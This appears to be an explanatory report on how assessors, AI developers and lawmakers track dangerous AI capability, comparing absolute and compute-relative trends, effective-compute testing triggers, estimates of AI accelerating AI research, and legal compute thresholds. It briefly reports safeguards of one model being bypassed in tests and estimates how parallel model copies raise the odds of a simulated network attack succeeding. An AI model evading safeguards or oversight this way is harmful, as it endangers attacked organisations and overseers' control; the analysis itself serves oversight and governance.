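Suppose a model like Cedar, the weak but efficient model in the first section, scores 0.5 units below the danger line, slightly less than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the developer then uses the same method with 100 times the compute, the score should rise by

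**0.168 × ln 100 ≈ 0.77**

The larger model would land 0.27 units above the line. Reaching the line would take about 20 times the compute (e^(0.5/0.168)). That multiple depends on the slope, which is uncertain. Across the three Llama families, it ranges from 12 to 65, so a hundredfold increase, which adds between 0.55 and 0.92 units, is enough in every case. Ho and colleagues also warn that the slope may change with scale.

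This calculation applies to any model 0.5 units below the line, efficient or not, but efficiency determines who can afford the larger run. If the first model took 10²⁶ FLOP, a run twenty times larger would take 2 × 10²⁷, four times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If a better method reached the same score with 10²⁵ FLOP, the larger run would take only 2 × 10²⁶, less than half of that estimate.

The best argument for compute-relative tracking is that an absolute assessor would treat two models with the same score alike, although one developer may be a single training run away from a dangerous model and the other may be unable to afford that run. A company that tried its method on a small model first may already have the chips for a large one, so the small model might provide only weeks or months of warning.

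An absolute assessor can get some warning by forecasting. If the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, a leading developer that is 0.5 units short of the line should reach it in about 11 months. Such a forecast needs no compute figures and works well for companies that improve at the usual pace, but not for one that has just found a much better method.

Another option is a safety buffer like the one Davidson and colleagues proposed, but a buffer large enough for a hundredfold scale-up would be very broad. If the danger line were at GPT-5's score of 2.65, this 0.77-unit buffer would cover every model above 1.88, including the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most developers of the models it covered would have had no surprising method.

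Absolute tracking can also miss the spread of a capability until a small developer releases a capable model. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Within a year, four Chinese companies released models that scored higher on Epoch AI's index with estimated totals of 4.2 to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh or an eighth as much. An assessor who watched only for record scores would have missed this drop in compute, because closed models with higher scores already existed. The drop may be smaller than estimated, since outsiders have tended to overestimate the compute behind Claude models.

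Residuals might not have revealed this spread either. A sevenfold or eightfold reduction in required compute in a year is close to the ordinary rate of progress, so all four models could have been roughly on trend. A compute-relative assessor has to track how fast the required compute is falling, as well as which models beat the trend, to see a capability spreading at the normal pace.

### A dangerous model that surprises nobody

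The best argument for absolute tracking is that it measures the capability people are worried about and works even when nothing unusual has happened. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it scored about the same as o3, one of the strongest public models of the time. A compute-relative assessor would still call Grok 4 a disappointment, because it apparently took far more compute than GPT-5 for a slightly lower score. If o3's level of capability had been dangerous, Grok 4's inefficiency would not have made it any safer.

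If compute and methods both grow at their usual rates, a series of models can become dangerous while every model in it has a residual of zero. At 0.55 units a year, the best models gain 1.1 units in two years, slightly more than the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The problem gets worse if the assessor keeps updating the trend. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier sped up around April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar change on the public index, from about 8 to 15 points a year. Two years after the change, a model on the new trend would be 0.67 units above the old one. An assessor who had refitted the trend to recent models would see no gap.

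These slopes measure capability against time, so part of the acceleration could come from faster growth in compute. But refitting can also hide an acceleration in a compute-relative trend. If better methods start to add 0.6 units a year instead of 0.3, models will exceed the trend only until the assessor refits it and 0.6 becomes the expected rate.

If an assessor never updates the trend, every new model will eventually look surprising. The assessor can instead keep two trends, a fixed one to show how far the whole field has moved and an updated one to show which models stand out from their contemporaries. Changes in the slope of the updated trend warrant a separate alarm.

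Compute-relative tracking also fails when developers keep training compute secret. Epoch AI's table gives index scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but no training compute. Outsiders can test these models but can't tell how efficiently they were trained. The largest developers are likely to reach dangerous capabilities first, so the method is least useful to outsiders for the models they most need to track.

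Even one uncertain figure can spoil a comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model nearly matched GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier and used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11 times as much. If efficiency normally improves 6-fold a year, six months of progress would explain a factor of about 2.4, leaving a factor of 4.6 apparently unexplained. But Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate "speculative", meaning it could be off by a factor of 31, so the unexplained gap may not exist.

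An assessor who looks only for large new training runs can also miss improved models. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. A direct test of hacking ability would catch the improvement even if the assessor didn't know how Z.ai achieved it.

Finally, compute-relative tracking flags some harmless models. Sometimes the cause is noise, but a real efficiency gain can be harmless too. The cost of training the ImageNet classifier fell about 200-fold in four years, partly because of cheaper chips, but a cheap program that labels photographs gives an attacker little. Such a gain is worth investigating if the method might also work for language models. Otherwise, investigating it takes time that the assessor could spend on a dangerous model.

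### What neither approach measures

Both approaches usually start from a test of one model in one set-up. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that a growing share of capability comes from what people do with a model after its developer has trained it. They describe three sources:

- **More inference compute.** A technique that repeatedly combines a model's attempts let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform on par with larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.
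- **Tools and surrounding software.** Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- **Restricted assets.** A government could combine a model with classified data or specialized equipment that the developer's testers never had.

Testing with good tools and a large inference budget reduces the problem for both approaches, but a developer can't try everything that users will later invent. Once someone publishes a good set-up, others can easily copy it.

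An attacker can also run many copies of a model, which makes an average score misleading. In the UK AISI / CAISI test, Kimi K3 got through about half of a simulated attack on a company network on average, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 copies succeeds is

**1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent**

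Many attempts can be affordable. AISI estimated that a run on the same network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model. A real attack would be harder, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while 20 failed break-ins on a real network could easily alert the victim. Copies that divide up the work could also do things that no single copy could, and repeated tests of one copy wouldn't show this.

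Both calculations also leave out safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Two models with the same score and training compute could therefore give a criminal very different amounts of help.

Wide use creates its own risks. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a model so common that a subtle flaw in it affects everyone at once. In connected systems such as financial markets, one AI agent's mistake could set off others. Detecting these risks requires records of how people use models and what goes wrong.

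| Case | Absolute tracking | Compute-relative tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model exactly on trend | Catches it | Misses it |
| Weak model whose efficient method is about to get much more compute | Misses it until the larger model exists | Catches it, if the method works at scale |
| Known capability spreading to small developers at the normal rate | Misses it until a capable small model appears | Catches it only by tracking the fall in required compute |
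| Faster progress across the whole field | Catches the rise in scores | Misses it if the trend keeps updating |
| Dangerous model with secret training compute | Catches it, given access for testing | Cannot judge it |
| Efficient but harmless model | Correctly raises no alarm | Raises an unnecessary alarm |
| Ordinary model with powerful tools or a large inference budget | Misses the gain unless tests include them | Misses the gain unless tests include them |
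| Many copies attacking together | Misses it if tests cover only one copy | Misses it if tests cover only one copy |
| Capable model with weak safeguards | Measures the capability but not the safeguards | Measures neither the danger nor the safeguards |
| Flaw in a very widely used model | Misses it | Misses it |

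## How do AI developers use effective compute and capability trends?

The safety policies that leading AI companies published in 2023 and 2024 called for new tests for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. More recently, Anthropic and Google have plotted a capability index against time to find out whether AI is speeding up their own research. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over an older reference method, so it combines the effects of compute and methods. A plot of capability over time also combines them. This is fine for scheduling tests, but a company needs to separate the two effects to explain why a model is above the trend.

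### Effective compute as a trigger for testing

Thorough testing for dangerous capabilities is slow, so companies can't repeat it after every small change to a model. The early policies set these triggers:

| Policy | Growth in effective compute | Other trigger | Months to reach it at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | 4× | Every three months | 5 |
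| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, beta version (December 2023) | More than 2× | A major algorithmic breakthrough | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) | 6× | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | 6.5 |

The last column uses Ho and colleagues' figures for the best models. Compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves just under 6-fold, so effective compute grows about 26-fold a year.

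Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without improvements in training techniques. The company planned to track it with measures such as loss on a test set. To do this, a developer fits a line of loss against compute for models trained with the old method, then finds the amount of compute at which that line reaches the new model's loss.

Suppose the last model tested was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and the next with 2 × 10²⁵, but the old training method would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same loss as the new model. The new method is then 2.5 times as efficient, and effective compute has grown 5-fold. That growth would have triggered new tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not yet at Google DeepMind.

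The result would have been the same if the developer had kept the old method and used five times the compute. An effective-compute trigger is therefore a form of absolute tracking, with capability expressed in units of compute. It has an advantage over counting FLOP, since a developer can't postpone a test by finding a training method that uses less compute. But it doesn't show whether a model is surprisingly efficient.

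Effective compute is also hard to measure. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a fourfold increase in compute corresponds to 0.23 units and a twofold increase to only 0.12, while the ordinary scatter between models is around 0.2. Loss is much less noisy, but a trigger based on pre-training loss would have missed nearly all of o1's gain over GPT-4o, because pre-training loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning.

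The companies have since revised these rules. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but applied it to automated tests in risky domains, and described the best way to calculate effective compute as an open research question. It also lengthened the time limit from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version replaced the sixfold figure with regular testing and alert thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold. The growth of reinforcement learning probably contributed to these changes, since large improvements no longer required a large new pre-training run.

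### From testing models to timing progress

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now also watch for the danger that AI might speed up AI development, which no test of a single model can measure. Google DeepMind explains in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that progress could become too fast for human oversight and governance to keep up. It has separate warning levels for accelerating AI research and for automating it, because either could increase the risk without the other.

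Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the equivalent threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026. The company meets it when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

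A chart of capability over time can show whether the first condition holds. The second also requires information about compute.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence in the report was too weak to support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it completely. METR asked for more leading indicators, which are measurements that give earlier warning. In an updated review, METR noted that Anthropic was already monitoring internally for signs of acceleration, but that this evidence was not public.

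Anthropic's main public indicator is AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of the internal and public tests overlap, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and 2 means it has doubled.

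The estimates rose during 2026. In the spring, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above a trend line rising 13.6 points a year, a gap within the margin of error. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 later gave a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, the one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7-fold, and an estimate that included unreleased models reached about 1.9-fold in November.

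### Google's above-trend model

By contrast, the automated research section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own research. It also reports that AI is automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

Google's evidence includes its General Capability Index, which combines results from 123 models on 92 benchmarks. The index had risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month. Gemini 4 Argon scored about 3.3, above this trend, and Google attributed the excess to more compute and organizational investment.

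The compute explanation is plausible. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google's parent, Alphabet, confirmed in July 2026 that pre-training of Gemini 4 was under way and called the run its most ambitious so far. Artificial Analysis notes that Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months, and that it scored 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash on the testing company's own index. A developer that releases a large model after mostly small ones could easily exceed its recent trend without changing its methods.

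But none of this is quantified, and to check the explanation, a reader would need Argon's training compute, the compute of the models behind the trend, and the number of index points that a tenfold increase in compute normally adds. Google doesn't normally disclose its models' training compute, and Epoch AI's table has no figure even for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outsiders therefore can't confirm or refute the developer's attribution.

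"Organizational investment" is another difficulty. If it means more researchers, or more effort from the same ones, it would raise scores mainly by producing better data and training methods. Google can reasonably distinguish this from AI automating its research, but an assessor looking for efficiency gains can't, because an efficient method is just as useful for training a dangerous model whether a larger human team or AI found it. Argon could therefore have a large residual even if Google's explanation is entirely correct.

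### Why time trends can't separate compute from methods

The formula behind the residual shows the problem. The expected score is a + k ln C + g t, where k is the effect of compute and g is the yearly gain from better methods. Suppose that training compute grows steadily, so that ln C = c + m t. Substituting this gives

**expected score = (a + kc) + (km + g)t**

The slope of a time trend is km + g, the contribution of growing compute plus the contribution of better methods. The chart shows only the total. For a single model that is d points above the time trend,

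**d = k ln X + r**

The chart gives d, but not X, the model's compute divided by the compute that was normal at its release date, or r, the model's residual against a compute trend. If the developer publishes the model's compute, an assessor can calculate X and then solve for r.

In a public example from November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

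Fable 5.2 scored roughly 5 to 7 points above the trend for November 2026. A trend of 14 points a year gives a score of about 167 for that month when it starts from o1-mini's score in September 2024 (136.6), and about 169 when it starts from o1's score in December 2024 (142.7).

A tenfold increase in compute adds about 8.5 points on this index, judging by how its scale compares with Ho and colleagues'. Anthropic could have gained those 5 to 7 points by training with 4 to 7 times the normal compute for that date, by using normal compute with methods 4 to 7 times as efficient as expected, or by combining smaller gains of both kinds. The score and the date fit all of these explanations equally well. Anthropic said in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but we can't determine from that how much compute this model took.

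Whether a model is above trend depends on which trend line is used. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, so almost any recent reasoning model would be far above a line fitted to them. In a separate analysis of whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI compared seven shapes of trend, including a single straight line, a line with one bend and an exponential curve. A model well above a straight line can be exactly on an exponential curve. The assessor would then conclude that progress is accelerating as expected, which is little more reassuring than finding a model above trend.

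### How much acceleration could compute explain?

Compute can more easily explain one high score than a lasting increase in the pace of progress. A developer can exceed the trend once by making a training run five times larger than usual. To sustain a steeper trend this way, it has to keep increasing its compute faster than before.

METR examined Anthropic's pace for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

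Ho and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what each ratio would require. They describe the industry's best models on a different index, so the results are only illustrative:

| Pace compared with before | Yearly growth in effective compute | Efficiency gain needed if compute still grows 4.5-fold | Compute growth needed if efficiency still improves 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 26× | 6× | 4.5× |
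| 1.1 | 37× | 8× | 6× |
| 1.4 | 98× | 22× | 17× |
| 1.9 | 500× | 110× | 86× |

Compute alone could easily explain a ratio of 1.1 but hardly one of 1.9, since no company can increase its training compute 86-fold every year. An outsider can therefore rule out compute alone as the explanation for 1.9 without seeing Anthropic's data, provided that the ratio is right and that compute raises scores about as much as Ho and colleagues estimate.

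The same row also gives a reason to question the ratio, because an efficiency gain of 110-fold a year would be far above the usual rate. Some of the gain might come from factors besides better training, such as preparing models for the benchmarks. METR offered two explanations for the lower result of 1.4 with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

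The table also treats all training compute as equally useful, but o1 showed that a small amount of reinforcement learning can raise scores far more than the same compute spent on pre-training. A company could therefore progress faster just by moving compute between stages. To detect this, an outsider would need compute figures for each stage, not only the total.

METR saw internal compute data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though they think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

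This would imply a very large change in how Anthropic's researchers work. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, points out that better methods are only one of the two sources of effective compute. If compute growth doesn't change, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. The figures behind the table give 2.9 times.

Cotra then assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments:

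**research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)**

Cotra widens the range from 2.5–3 times to 2–3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If experiment compute keeps growing at its usual rate, increasing output to 2–3 times its usual level takes 4–9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a 12-fold boost from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure, but staff estimates of this kind are unreliable, as METR had warned in its review of the February report.

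### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

Some critics think one unusually large model accounts for much of the speedup in progress. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests the model may have used more compute than the trend for Anthropic's models predicts. Leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Opus, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, progress could slow again once compute returns to its trend. The analysis found no reliable compute estimates to check it against.

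The unreleased models in METR's chart are evidence against a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models could fit this pattern, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the chart and found a compromise that also fits the data quite well, in which scores jump at Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. That acceleration is well below the factor of 2 in Anthropic's policy.

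The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. Epoch AI notes that the industry-wide acceleration of April 2024 roughly coincided with companies' turn to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

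This is the strongest alternative because it explains the timing without unusual growth in compute or help from AI. It is also consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. People still disagree about what has kept progress fast since then. If the cause was a switch to reinforcement learning, Anthropic's scores should continue along a steeper but straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of scores is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

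METR had other reasons for favouring AI as the main cause, but the public can't assess them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a fair concern, since competitors would want details of a more efficient method. But because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the second of Anthropic's two conditions, much as they have to rely on Google's for Argon.

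### How close Anthropic is to its own threshold

Wording matters when an estimate is close to a limit. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but added that its overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

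METR's later index estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has now met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

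## Why do laws use training compute as a threshold?

Anthropic and Google can follow their own progress with capability indexes because they have the test results and the compute figures. A lawmaker usually has neither, and often wants a rule to apply before a model exists. Most laws on advanced AI therefore use plain training compute, with no adjustment for efficiency:

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
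|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
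| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public reports on new models, incident reports and, for large companies, a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, for large developers | A safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### The two European thresholds

The European Union uses its lower figure to help decide which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute. The figure is only a guide, so a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not count as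 general-purpose.

The Commission preferred compute to a parameter count because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. For example, the guidelines describe two small models, discussed in the first section, and the one with 600 million parameters is above the compute threshold while the one with 3.8 billion is below it.

The higher figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate accurate to within 30 percent before the main training run starts. Developers of open-source models are exempt from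 some of the lighter duties, but they lose those exemptions above this threshold.

The total includes compute used for training after pre-training and for generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. But the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation doesn't count, so a developer could stay below 10²⁵ FLOP by distilling a model trained with well over that amount.

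### How a developer can contest the presumption

A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, using benchmark results or, before training, forecasts based on scaling laws. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as an argument, because it treats them as a way to manage the risk and not as evidence that there is none. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

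The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include benchmark results, the amount and quality of training data, and the number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 52*. The Commission could designate Oak, the invented model that is strong but falls just below the threshold.

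The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but its compute threshold doesn't rise automatically as those models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have been one of the world's best in 2023 and be far behind today, but its developer would still have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in late July 2026.

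As of April, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). The question became more pressing on August 2, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

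### Modified models

Many companies modify somebody else's model instead of training their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated large and small models differently.

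Reasoning models are a strong counterexample to the one-third rule's assumption that a modification must use a lot of compute to change a model significantly. The first phase of turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took only about 18 percent of V3's training compute. A different company doing this work would have been well under the limit, even though R1 was much better at reasoning. Distilling R1 into Llama 3.1 8B took about 0.1 percent of Llama's training compute and raised its score on GPQA Diamond by almost 19 points. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

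The limit doesn't apply to the original developer, because the Commission treats everything that developer does after the start of pre-training as part of the same model.

### American thresholds

President Biden's October 2023 executive order set a higher threshold because it was aimed at future models. Companies had to tell the government about plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, describe how they protected its parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order didn't require red-teaming, but as Heim and Koessler point out, a company with no results to report would have looked irresponsible. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

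Heim and Koessler were unsure about the order's separate threshold for biology. Specialized biological tools take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many more groups can afford to build them. Their abilities also depend more on data quality, and there is little research on how they improve with scale. The DNA model Evo 2 took about 22 times the threshold's compute, but it came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

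States have since filled some of the gap. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Every developer that trains a model above the threshold has to publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

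Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler compared training compute with the alternatives on several practical points. In simplified form, their assessment was:

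| | Training compute | Capability tests | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Crudely | More closely | As well as the score used to calculate it |
| Easy to measure | Yes | No | No |
| Hard to manipulate | Fairly | No | Depends on the score |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders can check it | Yes | With difficulty | With difficulty |

Capability tests are better than training compute on the most important criterion but worse on all the others. A rule about how a company protects a model during training, for example, can't depend on a test of the finished model. Heim and Koessler think effective compute, which companies used in their early safety policies, is best left to companies for now, because regulators lack the access and expertise to calculate it.

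They propose that the more burdensome a requirement is, the more accurate the measure that triggers it should be. A crude measure is good enough to decide who must notify the government and test a model, because a mistake has relatively minor consequences. Expensive safeguards should depend on the test results, and a company should be able to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

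Compute thresholds also spare small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming a low rental price and leaving out salaries and experiments. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate of tens of millions of euros for 10²⁵. Most universities and start-ups cannot afford even the lower estimate, although Heim and Koessler note that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

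Outsiders can check training compute only to a limited extent. A company that rents out chips can count how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or code. But when a developer owns its data centers, there is no rental company to keep that count, and outside estimates can be far off. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what developers tell them.

### The case against

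The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes her argument for policymakers. Cohere sells language models, so it had a commercial interest in these rules, but its main objections don't depend on that interest.

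Hooker and Cohere argue that compute is an unreliable guide to capability, which also depends on data quality, architecture and post-training. One of their examples is Falcon 180B, which did worse than Llama 3 8B, a model less than a twentieth of its size. Comparing the two by size exaggerates the problem for a compute threshold. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion, so Falcon used only about 5 times as much compute. Compute still ranks the two models wrongly, but by much less than size does. Llama also came out seven months later, and if the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, that delay would account for a factor of nearly 3 in the compute gap.

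Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, and that a crude proxy is good enough for a first filter. They also distinguished progress from evasion, arguing that a developer using existing methods can't cut its compute without making its model weaker. This was a good reply in 2024, but distillation weakens it, because a developer can now save a lot of compute with a well-known method, and European rules don't count the compute used to train the teacher model.

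The two sides also disagreed about post-training. Cohere listed techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use, that improve a model with little or no extra training compute. Heim and Koessler accepted that such techniques could be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, and suggested that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future techniques. They doubted that post-training would let a model skip several generations of scaling. The gain from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1, released later in 2024, exceeded that tenfold margin on Ho and colleagues' scale. But large models benefited from reasoning training too, so compute remained a reasonable guide to which companies would be at the frontier.

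Cohere's other main objection is that risk depends on things that compute doesn't measure, such as where people use a model and what safeguards it has. Heim and Koessler largely agree, and think most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring, for instance, calls for rules on hiring software of any size, and copyright rules should cover all general-purpose models. The two sides still disagree about whether a compute threshold, used as a crude filter, does more good than harm. Cohere worries that it would draw scrutiny away from risky models below the threshold, and a regulator with a small staff could easily overlook them.

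In July 2024, Cohere complained that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. That was true of the US threshold, but one developer had already officially reported a model above the European one, and outsiders believed that several others, including GPT-4, had crossed it too. The complaint in Europe now is that too many models are about to cross the threshold.

### Why efficiency gains create a dilemma

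The hardest objection to answer is that a fixed compute threshold corresponds to more and more capability as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, which is a low estimate, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in late 2023 would need only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP three years later. A threshold meant to catch that level of capability would have to fall by a factor of 27 over the same period.

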